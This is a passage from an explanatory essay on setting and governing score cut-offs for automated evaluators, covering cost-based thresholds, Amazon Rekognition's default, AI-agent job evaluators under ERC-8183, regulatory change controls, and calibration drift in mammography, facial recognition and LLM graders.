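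Cut-offs tuned for different classes are sometimes far apart. Hosseini Azad and Baradaran Shokouhi cite work by Tang and colleagues, who classified signs of Alzheimer's disease in images of brain tissue using a cut-off of 0.91 for one type of plaque and 0.10 for another. A single cut-off of 0.5 would have been far from both. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the errors differ in seriousness or the scores run lower for one type.

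### Operators who keep the default

Separate cut-offs help only if somebody sets them. Many tools come with a single default, which may not suit any particular task. For example, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, turns a probability into a yes-or-no answer at 0.5 by default. Its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* describes this cut-off as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

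A 2018 dispute over a default cut-off involved Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, leaving the similarity cut-off at its default of 80%. According to Amazon's reply, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the test produced 28 incorrect matches out of 535.

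Amazon objected to the 80% cut-off. A spokeswoman, quoted in WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects*, said it was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. The company then raised its recommendation to 99%. POGO's *About Face*, a timeline by a watchdog group, lists an earlier, less strict Amazon post on using the system to find persons of interest, with an example set to 85%.

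An expert interviewed for Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) sided with Amazon, saying that it is always up to the user to set an appropriate cut-off. The ACLU of Northern California replied that Amazon made no effort to ask users what they wanted the software for and gave them all the same 80% cut-off. Both had a point, because labelling a photograph of a chair and identifying a suspect need different cut-offs when the errors have such different consequences. But advice in a manual did not ensure that a police force used the right one.

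Gizmodo then asked the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, whether it followed the 99% advice. "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold," a spokesperson answered. Business Insider reported that every search showed deputies five possible matches, however weak, without the confidence ratings. Amazon told Gizmodo that failing to use 99% did not count as irresponsible use, so its recommendation had little force.

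The sheriff's office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads and barred investigators from acting on a match alone, so every case was in the review band. One of its own slides showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a cut-off of 99% might have hidden. Amazon's documentation also allowed police to go below 99% when a larger set of candidates was useful, as in a search for a missing person. This agrees with the cost rule, because overlooking a missing person is serious and an officer can quickly dismiss a wrong face. But it supports a lower cut-off for missing persons, whereas an unnamed source told Gizmodo that the office used the software with no cut-off in cases ranging from theft to homicide.

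The marketplace could avoid the problem by having no default cut-off. The evaluator could send every job in a new category to staff until somebody enters the costs. That would be expensive for a while, at 4 for each payment check. But if the new category automatically inherits the tagging cut-off of 0.80, a payment check that only just passes has an expected cost of 40.

### Evaluators that must say yes or no

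The cost rule also matters when nobody can review the doubtful cases. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs that AI agents buy and sell on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The client puts the payment into escrow, the provider submits the work, and a named evaluator either marks the job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

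If the only options are approval and rejection, the right cut-offs in the running example are 0.50 for tagging and 0.91 for payment checks. They are more than twice as far apart as the two approval cut-offs are when human review is also an option. At a score of 0.70, approving a tagging job costs 3 on average and rejecting it costs 7. At the same score, approving a payment check costs 60 and rejecting it costs 14.

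The proposal is still a draft, and the accounts of its use by evaluators come from a forum thread, *ERC-8183* (2026), where builders describe their own test systems. One evaluator, Agent Health Monitor, scores the provider's digital wallet from 0 to 100, weighting solvency at 30% and consistent behaviour at 70%. The score does not measure the quality of the work, so a 58 does not mean a 58% chance that the job is good. By default, grades A and B led to immediate payment, C to escrow, and D and F to rejection.

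In April 2026, it scored the provider in a test called job 7 at 58, a grade D, and rejected the job. Another participant then explained in the *ERC-8183* thread that the provider was a randomly generated test wallet with no history. Later, in job 3 on a new set of contracts, a different provider with no history also got 58 and a D, but the thread records an approval. The operator explained that the monitor had marked its confidence as "insufficient", and that rejecting a job on such a verdict "isn't defensible".

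The two scores were the same because each wallet got 75 for solvency and 50 for behaviour. The operator described that 50 as a baseline for a wallet with too little data to analyse, so 58 was roughly the score the monitor gave to a wallet with no data. The jobs did not belong to different categories with different costs, so the cost rule cannot justify the different outcomes. The outcomes differed because the operator had changed his mind about how to treat missing evidence.

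After job 7, he let each service that uses the monitor choose which grades lead to payment, escrow or rejection, while keeping the scoring the same for everyone. This is a small version of what the cost rule supports, a common score with separate cut-offs. It would not have solved the problem in job 3, because moving the cut-off for grade D treats an unknown provider and one with a poor record alike if both score 58. To tell them apart, the system also has to use the confidence flag.

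Job 3 led the builder of the test contracts to ask whether evaluators should have a third option, "abstain". In the *ERC-8183* thread, the monitor's operator argued against it:

- A verdict with a low-confidence flag gives the client more information than an abstention.
- An easy way out would remove the pressure on evaluators to improve their methods.
- A case that one evaluator cannot assess may be easy for another that uses a different method.
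- Passing the job to another evaluator could go on for ever if each one abstained, and a partial penalty for abstaining could still make it more attractive than committing to a verdict.
- Software around the evaluator can hold doubtful jobs without any change to the standard.

The builder agreed, and they kept the two outcomes.

Some of these arguments are weak. A low-confidence flag is little help to a client whose money has already gone to the provider. If another evaluator may be able to assess the job, that is a reason to pass it on, and a limit on the number of transfers would prevent an endless loop. The last argument is the most persuasive, because an evaluator can ask a person for help before it gives its verdict. The standard already allows this if the answer arrives before the deadline.

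Without such a hold, an evaluator with no information about a provider must still approve or reject the work. If half of all unknown providers do good work, approving a tagging job and rejecting it both lead to an average loss of 5. For checking payment software, the average loss is 100 for approval and 10 for rejection, so the operator's choice in job 3 would be a bad rule for that task.

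## The case for changing cut-offs only through a controlled procedure

Even a well-chosen cut-off may need to change when costs do, but changing it can be unfair to the people affected. The operator in job 3 may have been right to stop rejecting providers with no history, but the provider in job 7 had already lost its job by then. A third position allows separate cut-offs and lets the marketplace revise them if a named body makes each change, based on recorded evidence and within limits it cannot change itself. The marketplace must also give notice, keep a record of every version and be able to return to an earlier one.

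### What each element prevents

| Element | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A named body decides | Whoever is on duty moves the cut-off, and nobody answers for the result |
| Recorded evidence | Managers treat a long queue as proof that the cut-off is too high |
| Fixed outer limits | Ten small reductions take the cut-off from 0.98 to 0.93 |
| Advance notice | Workers discover a stricter cut-off when their pay doesn't arrive |
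| Version history | Nobody can tell which cut-off applied to a disputed job |
| A way back | Staff have to reconstruct the old settings while bad jobs go through |
| Expiry date | A temporary reduction stays because nobody asks to end it |

The version history has to cover the cut-off, the evaluator and any correction to the evaluator's scores, since changing any of them can alter which jobs pass.

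### A change record for payment checks

Suppose the marketplace's head of operations asks to lower the approval cut-off for payment checks from 0.98 to 0.97. At the costs used so far, the request should fail. About ten checks a week score between 0.97 and 0.98. Approving them without review saves 10 × 4 = 40 a week in review costs, but on average 2.5% of them are faulty, which costs 10 × 0.025 × 200 = 50.

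The request makes sense only if something has changed. Say that checkout code has become more complicated, so a review takes half as long again and costs 6. The cost rule now gives 1 − 6/200 = 0.97, and the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Approval cut-off for payment checks, from 0.98 to 0.97 |
| Lower limit | 0.95 |
| Reason | The average cost of a review has risen from 4 to 6 |
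| Evidence | Staff reviewed 520 checks in this range last year and found 13 faulty (2.5%) |
| Reviews saved | 10 a week, worth 60 |
| Expected false approvals | 0.25 a week, costing 50 |
| Evaluator and score correction | Same versions as in the evidence |
| Approver | Risk committee, on which the head of operations has no vote |
| Start | 14 days after publication |
| Expiry | 13 weeks later, returning to 0.98 unless the committee renews the change |
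| Early return to 0.98 | If the evaluator changes or seven faults come to light |

With 13 faults in 520 checks, the true fault rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 4.2%. The change loses money above 3%, which is a good reason to make it temporary. The committee expects about three false approvals in the 13 weeks, and seven or more would occur by chance only about one time in 20. But payment faults can take weeks to surface, so the seventh may appear too late to trigger an early return.

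The committee should examine the cost of a review most closely, because the person asking for the change may control it. If the head of operations leaves reviewers' posts empty, the remaining reviewers' time becomes scarcer, and the same formula seems to justify a lower cut-off. The record should therefore show whether reviews have become harder or the marketplace has hired too few reviewers.

### New York's rule on alert thresholds

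Financial firms in New York already have to keep records of this kind. Part 504 of the state's financial regulations covers the systems that banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters use to detect money laundering. A typical system raises an alert when a pattern of payments passes a threshold, and staff decide whether to report it. Raising an alert threshold is like lowering the marketplace's approval cut-off, because more cases go through without anyone looking at them.

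Part 504, as reprinted by Justia, lets each institution choose its own thresholds. The institution must document the thresholds and the assumptions behind them, test the system before and after introducing it, and keep analysing whether the thresholds are still relevant. It also needs policies for controlling, reporting and auditing changes. Part 504 does not require institutions to tell customers about a new threshold, which makes sense because some customers may be laundering money.

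New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) first proposed a stricter rule. A marked-up copy of its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows that the draft would have banned institutions from changing their systems in order to file fewer reports, or because they lacked the resources to review all the alerts. The final version drops this ban. Instead, institutions must document any serious weakness they find and their plans to fix it, and the board or a senior officer must confirm each year that the system complies.

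The ban would have covered the marketplace manager who lowers a cut-off to clear a queue. It might have been hard to enforce, because a bank could usually give another reason for the same change. Still, it would have given a compliance officer clear grounds to refuse it.

NYDFS has penalised firms that could not justify their thresholds. In an order against Robinhood Crypto, quoted by Thomson Reuters, it criticised an "extremely high and arbitrary" threshold of $250,000 in transactions over six months. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that NYDFS also found that the company had violated Part 504 and made an improper certification.

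Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, had something close to a three-way rule for Bitcoin transfers. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), one check raised an alert only if the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the transfer automatically only above 10%. NYDFS objected to an alert threshold above 0% without a supporting risk analysis, because sending any amount to such wallets is illegal. NYDFS relied on its rules for money transmitters and virtual currency firms, not on Part 504, and the $40 million penalty also covered many other failings.

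One of those failings was a backlog of alerts, which grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. NYDFS examined the company's conduct up to September 2022 and settled the case in 2025. A regulator can check documented thresholds, but the check may come years after the harm.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

The FDA can review a change to a device before the manufacturer makes it. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts.

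The manufacturer must state its acceptance criteria in the plan. If a change fails to meet them and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not make the change. A significant departure from the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can take legal action against a manufacturer that goes ahead without one. The plan also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about updates, and the FDA suggests considering when to return devices to an earlier version.

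One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original device's. A similar margin could limit changes to a cut-off. For example, the margin might allow the chest X-ray software described earlier to miss at most two more fractures in every 100. The manufacturer then could not move from the lower cut-off to the higher one, which misses four more, no matter how many false alarms this prevented.

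The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. A comparison with the original would have shown the combined effect of the marketplace manager's ten small reductions.

Manufacturers have used these plans for real updates, including one to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for identifying patients with and without the disease. The developers also had to check that it performed acceptably in subgroups compared with the previous version.

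The FDA will consider plans under which software makes changes automatically, as a self-adjusting cut-off would, and suggests setting limits on those changes. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. Normally, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that no new assessment is needed if the provider defined the change during the first one, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. It is therefore unclear whether "any approval cut-off between 0.95 and 0.99" would be precise enough.

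### Waiting before a change takes effect

Blockchain software can enforce a waiting period, called a timelock, before anyone can carry out a proposed change. This gives users a chance to object or leave. In the forum discussion of the job standard proposed by Crapis and colleagues, one builder describes a two-day timelock on changes to the evaluation fee, and another relies on a 48-hour delay to safeguard transfers of administrators' powers. The same mechanism could delay changes to a cut-off, although neither of these delays applies to one.

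Two weeks' notice of a change to the marketplace's cut-off would keep people informed. It would also provide some of the commitment that Kydland and Prescott sought from slow-changing rules, because a manager could not lower the cut-off to clear today's queue. Two days' notice might be too short to prevent this, and a delay of any length would not help if nobody read the notices.

### What European law requires

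Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

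The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a company that only supplies credit scores is itself making automated decisions if lenders draw strongly on those scores. In the case (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor assessment of her from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

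Neither Article 22 nor the ruling sets a numerical cut-off, but they make the edges of the review band legally important. If the marketplace raises its rejection cut-off for payment checks from 0.20 to 0.30, a job that scores 0.25 is rejected automatically instead of going to a human reviewer, and the worker isn't paid. One lost payment may not count as a significant effect, but repeated rejections that cut off somebody's income could. Under the Court's reasoning, adding a reviewer might not help if the reviewer almost always follows the score. The rights under Article 22 belong to people, so the marketplace's AI agents cannot claim them.

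Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act counts some systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so these requirements may apply to the marketplace's evaluator.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including those in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not require cut-offs to be adjustable. A marketplace with a fixed cut-off could comply if staff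 can reverse individual decisions and stop the system.

### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

A committee that meets once a month and gives two weeks' notice could take six weeks to respond to a faulty update. If an update raises payment-check scores by 0.02 but the work is no better, then on the earlier assumptions about 20 more checks a week get through without review, at a net cost of 40 a week. The marketplace can probably tolerate that for six weeks. But if the update raises scores by 0.10, the net cost is 1,000 a week, and about 42 faulty checks get through before the committee's decision takes effect.

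Medical regulators face the same difficulty. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after its release, argues that current rules provide no systematic response when an algorithm's performance drifts. The FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual decline because such a decline isn't a reportable event. Change plans only partly solve this. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* points out that they cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them.

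The marketplace could respond by letting a duty manager tighten the rules immediately, while only the committee can loosen them. Tightening should mean sending more jobs to people, by raising the approval cut-off or lowering the rejection cut-off. Raising the rejection cut-off should not count, because it leaves more workers unpaid without a person's decision. The duty manager should also be able to suspend automatic approval, because after a bad update even a cut-off of 0.99 may let too many faulty jobs through.

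Making cut-offs easy to tighten also has drawbacks. If the approval cut-off for payment checks rises from 0.98 to 0.99, staff have to review extra jobs, of which about 1.5% are faulty. At the original costs, each of these reviews costs 4 and prevents only 3 of harm on average. If every scare raises the cut-off and only a committee can lower it, the cut-off will tend to rise over time, and good workers will wait longer for their pay. Emergency tightening should therefore expire as well, perhaps after 30 days, unless the committee confirms it.

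Emergency powers to loosen a cut-off are more dangerous, since managers could make a two-week reduction permanent by repeatedly renewing it. If the marketplace allows such reductions at all, it could limit them to two a year, because a manager who needs a third probably has a staffing problem rather than an emergency. It could also ban renewals and keep the 0.95 minimum in force throughout.

A controlled procedure helps little if the committee approves whatever operators request. Even a cautious decision can be undone. British police leaders reversed a stricter face-search setting after forces complained that it produced fewer leads. Acceptance criteria written before a request arrives, as in the FDA's plans, make it harder for a committee to give way. Publishing every request and its outcome would also let outsiders see whether the committee ever refuses.

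The 0.95 minimum is the best protection against a compliant committee, but only if someone outside the marketplace's management must approve any change to it. The FDA has this kind of veto over medical device manufacturers, and a private marketplace could give a similar one to an insurer or to representatives of its customers and workers. Without some outside check, the marketplace's owners can abandon the procedure whenever it becomes inconvenient.

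## Whether a cut-off keeps its meaning when models, equipment or inputs change

Even if a committee keeps a cut-off unchanged for years, its effect can shift because the meaning of a score can change, which engineers call calibration drift. In the earlier example, an update raised the evaluator's scores.

### Three causes of drift

A cut-off's meaning can change for three reasons. The first is a change in the inputs, such as when taggers who used to label daytime street scenes start to receive photographs taken at night, which the evaluator scores less reliably. The second is a change in the base rate, the share of jobs that deserve approval. If the marketplace admits many careless workers, more of the jobs will be bad, even if the evaluator is as good as ever at telling good jobs from bad. The third is a change in the evaluator, or in equipment that supplies its data, such as a camera.

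The table applies invented examples of each to the 1,000 cases that illustrated the three-way rule, with the cut-offs still at 0.90 and 0.20.

| What changes | Escalation rate | False approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 24 | 4.0% |
| Good jobs fall from 72.5% to 50% of the total | 30% | 44 | 9.9% |
| 200 jobs are night photographs, and all of them score in the review band | 40% | 19 | 4.0% |
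| 200 jobs are night photographs with the usual spread of scores, but 20% of those approved are wrong | 25% | 43 | 7.2% |
| A new evaluator gives higher scores, which lifts 80 jobs (12 of them bad) from review to approval and 10 from rejection to review | 18% | 36 | 5.3% |

The escalation rate is a poor guide to whether approvals are still accurate. It is highest when approvals are as accurate as before, and it stays at 25% while false approvals nearly double. After the update it falls, which looks like an improvement, but more bad jobs are approved.

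The remedy depends on what changed. If the base rate changed, Elkan's odds formula corrects the scores, but only if someone knows the new rate. If the change is night photographs or a new evaluator, the marketplace needs new outcomes before it can interpret the scores.

### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The best-documented case of equipment drift is in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries and colleagues, 2023). The study ran a commercial AI system, Mia, on past mammograms from NHS Grampian, a regional health service in Scotland, to see whether it would work at a new site. Mia gives each woman's images a score from 0 to 1, and a high score means that cancer is likely. It recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is at or above 0.1117, a cut-off the vendor had set in advance.

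The data covered 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. Two people read each set of images, a third settled disagreements, and the service recalled 5.0% of the women. Mia ranked the women well, scoring a woman with a cancer found at screening higher than a woman without one about 95% of the time. But at the preset cut-off it would have recalled nearly half of the women.

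The vendor then used some of the data to recalibrate the cut-off. These are the results for the other 45,444 screens, which included 303 cancers.

| | Women recalled | Cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset cut-off | 48.3% | 298 (98.3%) |
| Mia, recalibrated cut-offs | 13.0% | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 (86.1%) |

Recalibration would have spared 16,033 women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. The comparison with the human reader is harder to interpret because the service's readers had found all 303 cancers. Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that were found between screening rounds, after the readers had cleared the women.

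The vendor needed two attempts to reach 13.0%. It first calculated a single new cut-off for the site, 0.2938. When the researchers plotted monthly recalls at that setting, they saw a sudden jump on four of the five mammography machines, at different dates. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new. The first human reader's rate changed little, from 3.8–6.9% to 2.5–7.9%. The vendor therefore set two cut-offs, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new.

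Recalls roughly tripled during the study even though neither Mia's algorithm nor its cut-off had changed. This weakens the argument that locking a device keeps its test results valid. A service that locks its AI also has to control the equipment that produces its inputs, or at least test the two together after each upgrade. Even after recalibration, recall rates ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five machines.

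The study covered one product at one site, and it used old images, so no woman was recalled because of Mia. The researchers considered letting each centre set its own cut-off, but warned that many would lack the data or expertise to do it well.

### Essex Police and the setting of 55

A cut-off can also lose its meaning when it is used with another product or in another location. Essex Police uses Corsight software to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist of people it is looking for. In an early assessment, the force promised to set the cut-off "at 0.6 or above" so that false alerts would be equally rare across demographic groups. Computer Weekly reported that this figure came from a test of NeoFace V4, an NEC product that Essex Police did not use. Vendors use different similarity scales, so the NeoFace test was no evidence for any setting of Corsight's software.

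The force later used a cut-off of 55 on Corsight's scale, and two tests at that setting gave very different results. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found that the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist. A University of Cambridge field test found that it recognised 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

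Both tests used people walking past cameras in public, so this gap is not one between the laboratory and the street. The National Physical Laboratory replayed video from London, which the Metropolitan Police had recorded in 2022 to test NeoFace. It shows 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, who walked through the crowd up to ten times each. The organisers told them to walk normally but not to look down at their phones, and every day of filming was bright and sunny. The Cambridge researchers worked with paid actors and the force's own system in the first half of 2025.

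Even within the London footage, the software recognised 93% of people at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% on Oxford Street on another at the same cut-off, a statistically significant difference. So place and date matter, but 84% is still far above 50.7%. The rest of the gap could come from the cameras, the light, the watchlist photographs, the software version or the way the actors walked, and the effects of these can't be separated using the two overall figures. The field test is the better guide to how many wanted people Essex Police will find at a cut-off of 55, because it measured the system the force used. The London footage is better for comparing products, because both vendors' software has now run on it.

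The number of false alerts at a given cut-off also depends on the size of the watchlist. The laboratory searched a list of 180,000 faces and scaled its results down, assuming that a list with a tenth of the faces produces about a tenth of the false alerts. At a cut-off of 55, this gives one false alert for every 5,700 people who pass the camera with 18,000 faces on the list, and one for every 57,000 with 1,800. A force that makes its watchlist ten times larger without changing the cut-off should therefore expect about ten times as many false alerts.

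Essex Police stopped its deployments after the Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people than others, as Wilding and Booth reported in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains why the force later returned to the same setting. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had advised against setting the cut-off above 55, or below 50 except in exceptional circumstances. Lowering it to 51 was possible, but he thought 1.7% more identifications might not be worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

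Those two figures come from the London footage, where the software already recognised 89% of people. If it recognises only half of people in Essex, lowering the cut-off might raise that share by more. The 0.23% increase in false alerts also needs checking. If it means percentage points, it is over ten times the total false-alert rate at a cut-off of 55 with an 18,000-face list (0.017%). It probably refers to the 180,000-face list, in which case the increase on the smaller list would be only about 0.02 points.

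Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that, after deployments resumed in April 2026, Corsight announced 57 arrests and no false matches from scans of 353,000 faces. Live results like these cannot show whether the system recognises 89% of wanted people or 51%, because they do not record the wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert.

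### Replacing the model behind an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator usually runs on a language model that its developer replaces every few months. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how this affects scores by having 12 models grade the same student essays, including 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer version from the same company, and the average mark changed in every pair.

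| Old model → new model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A school that switched its AI grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen marks fall sharply, even though its pupils were writing as well as before. The usual check on an AI grader is how well its marks correlate with human marks. That check would not have revealed the cause, because correlation stays the same when every mark shifts by the same amount. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest gave marks 219 points lower on average than the most lenient.

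The harm depends on where the cut-off is. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with human markers but would have failed with Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to correct the model's average mark. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so the model still put about a quarter of essays on the wrong side of the cut-off. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays and are also imperfect, but the comparison between versions doesn't depend on them.

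Changing the model can do more than shift the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of open models score several hundred machine-learning research proposals, and found three kinds of change.

| What happens to the scores | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They move up or down together | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 became more lenient | Recalibrate |
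| Cases change order | Gemma 3 → 4 became harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score the cases again, or keep the old model |
| They bunch together | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new model |

Moving the cut-off deals only with the change in the first row. If two jobs have swapped places, no cut-off can restore the old order. The new order may be better, as it was when Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than Gemma 3 had. But the marketplace still could not carry over a cut-off it had tested on the old order. In the Mistral case, the new version had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, though it still wrote a different, specific assessment of each one. An operator who looked only at the average would have concluded that the new version was a little generous.

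Some of the disagreement between versions is random variation between runs. After the Mistral change, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different, only about 14 percentage points more than when the same version was run twice.

A newer model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Qwen became more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 and moved 33% of proposals across the cut-off. Recalibration reduced this to 19%. Newer models are also not reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared upgrades in two other series of models and found a robust gain from only one upgrade, between two of the smallest models.

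The marketplace can test for these changes by keeping a set of old jobs with verified outcomes and having both the old and new evaluators score them before the switch. In Sunkavalli's data, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes most of the time, while the smallest change needed about 100. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 scoring calls that checks first for bunched scores, then for changes in their order, and finally for a shift in their average.

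A company may not be able to keep using the same model. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from the platform he was using, and he had to finish without it. A marketplace that rents its model from another company therefore can't promise the fixed evaluator that the commitment argument requires, though it could if it ran an open model on its own computers.

### Cut-offs that adjust themselves

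Instead of looking for drift and then correcting it, the marketplace could use a self-adjusting cut-off. The best-known method is in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). Its algorithm gives a range of possible answers, designed to include the right one, say, 90% of the time. It widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success.

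The same idea works for an approval cut-off:

new cut-off = old cut-off + step × (error − target)

Here "error" is 1 if the system approves a bad job and 0 otherwise, including when it sends the job to a person. With a target of 0.01 and a step of 0.005, a false approval raises the cut-off by 0.005 × 0.99 = 0.00495. Any other outcome lowers it by 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, so it takes 99 of them to reverse the increase from one false approval.

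The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After *T* jobs, the cut-off has moved by step × (errors − target × *T*), and therefore

errors = target × *T* + (final cut-off − starting cut-off) ÷ step

The cut-off can't rise far above 1. Once it passes 1, no job can score high enough for approval, so there are no false approvals and the cut-off comes down again. If it starts at 0.98, it can rise by less than 0.025 in total, and 0.025 ÷ 0.005 = 5. The marketplace will therefore make fewer than 105 false approvals in 10,000 jobs, however much the jobs or the evaluator change, as long as it learns the outcome of each approval before the next decision.

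Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate of their ranges settles at the target. For the marketplace, the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error rate, because approving everything doesn't make every job bad.

They also tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed setting fell well short of 90% during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to it. They chose the four shares in their main chart because the fixed setting had clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 shares they examined.

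The guarantee covers only the total number of errors. If payment checks make up a tenth of the jobs, the evaluator could wrongly approve 10% of them and still meet the 1% target, provided it wrongly approved no tags. Setting a separate cut-off for each category fixes that, but each cut-off is then adjusted using fewer outcomes. Gibbs and Candès also give results about accuracy at particular moments, but these need more assumptions. According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), some of those assumptions are hard to justify when conditions are changing, because the operator should then be refitting the model and its scores on recent data.

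*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes the method as highly sensitive to the step size, since a small step makes it slow to adapt and a large one makes the cut-off jump around. Even with a step of 0.005, 200 jobs in a row without a false approval lower the cut-off from 0.98 to 0.97. The marketplace's committee wanted evidence from 520 reviewed checks for the same reduction. If the true error rate is a steady 1%, about 13% of runs that long contain no error, so the cut-off would often fall that far by luck.

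### How a moving cut-off can hide a failing model

Suppose a cut-off adjusts to keep wrong approvals at 1% of all jobs, and the evaluator used to approve 600 of every 1,000 jobs, 10 of them wrongly. The evaluator then breaks down, so that half the jobs with its highest scores are bad. The cut-off rises until only 20 jobs in 1,000 are approved, 10 of them wrongly, and 580 more jobs go to staff. Wrong approvals are still 1% of all jobs, so the target is met, but half of the approved jobs are now bad.

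Counting errors as a share of approvals instead would expose the failure, but if only approvals can move the cut-off, it will get stuck once it passes 1 because there will be no more approvals.

The marketplace should therefore watch for changes in the cut-off, as well as in the number of approvals, as a warning sign. It could also limit how far the cut-off moves. A lower limit of 0.95 keeps the guarantee intact, because it can only send more jobs to people. An upper limit of 0.99 removes the guarantee, because a broken evaluator could keep approving bad jobs indefinitely with the cut-off at 0.99. A manager may want an upper limit to protect reviewers from too many cases, but would then have to give up the cap on errors.

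### Late and missing outcomes

The calculation above assumed that the marketplace learns each outcome at once, but payment faults appear later. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that late outcomes add roughly one error to the worst case for each decision made during the longest delay. If the marketplace handles 500 payment checks a week and faults take up to six weeks to appear, that is 3,000 more possible errors, over a tenth of a year's work. Reaching that number would take six weeks of uninterrupted bad jobs, but a guarantee that allows for it is of little use.

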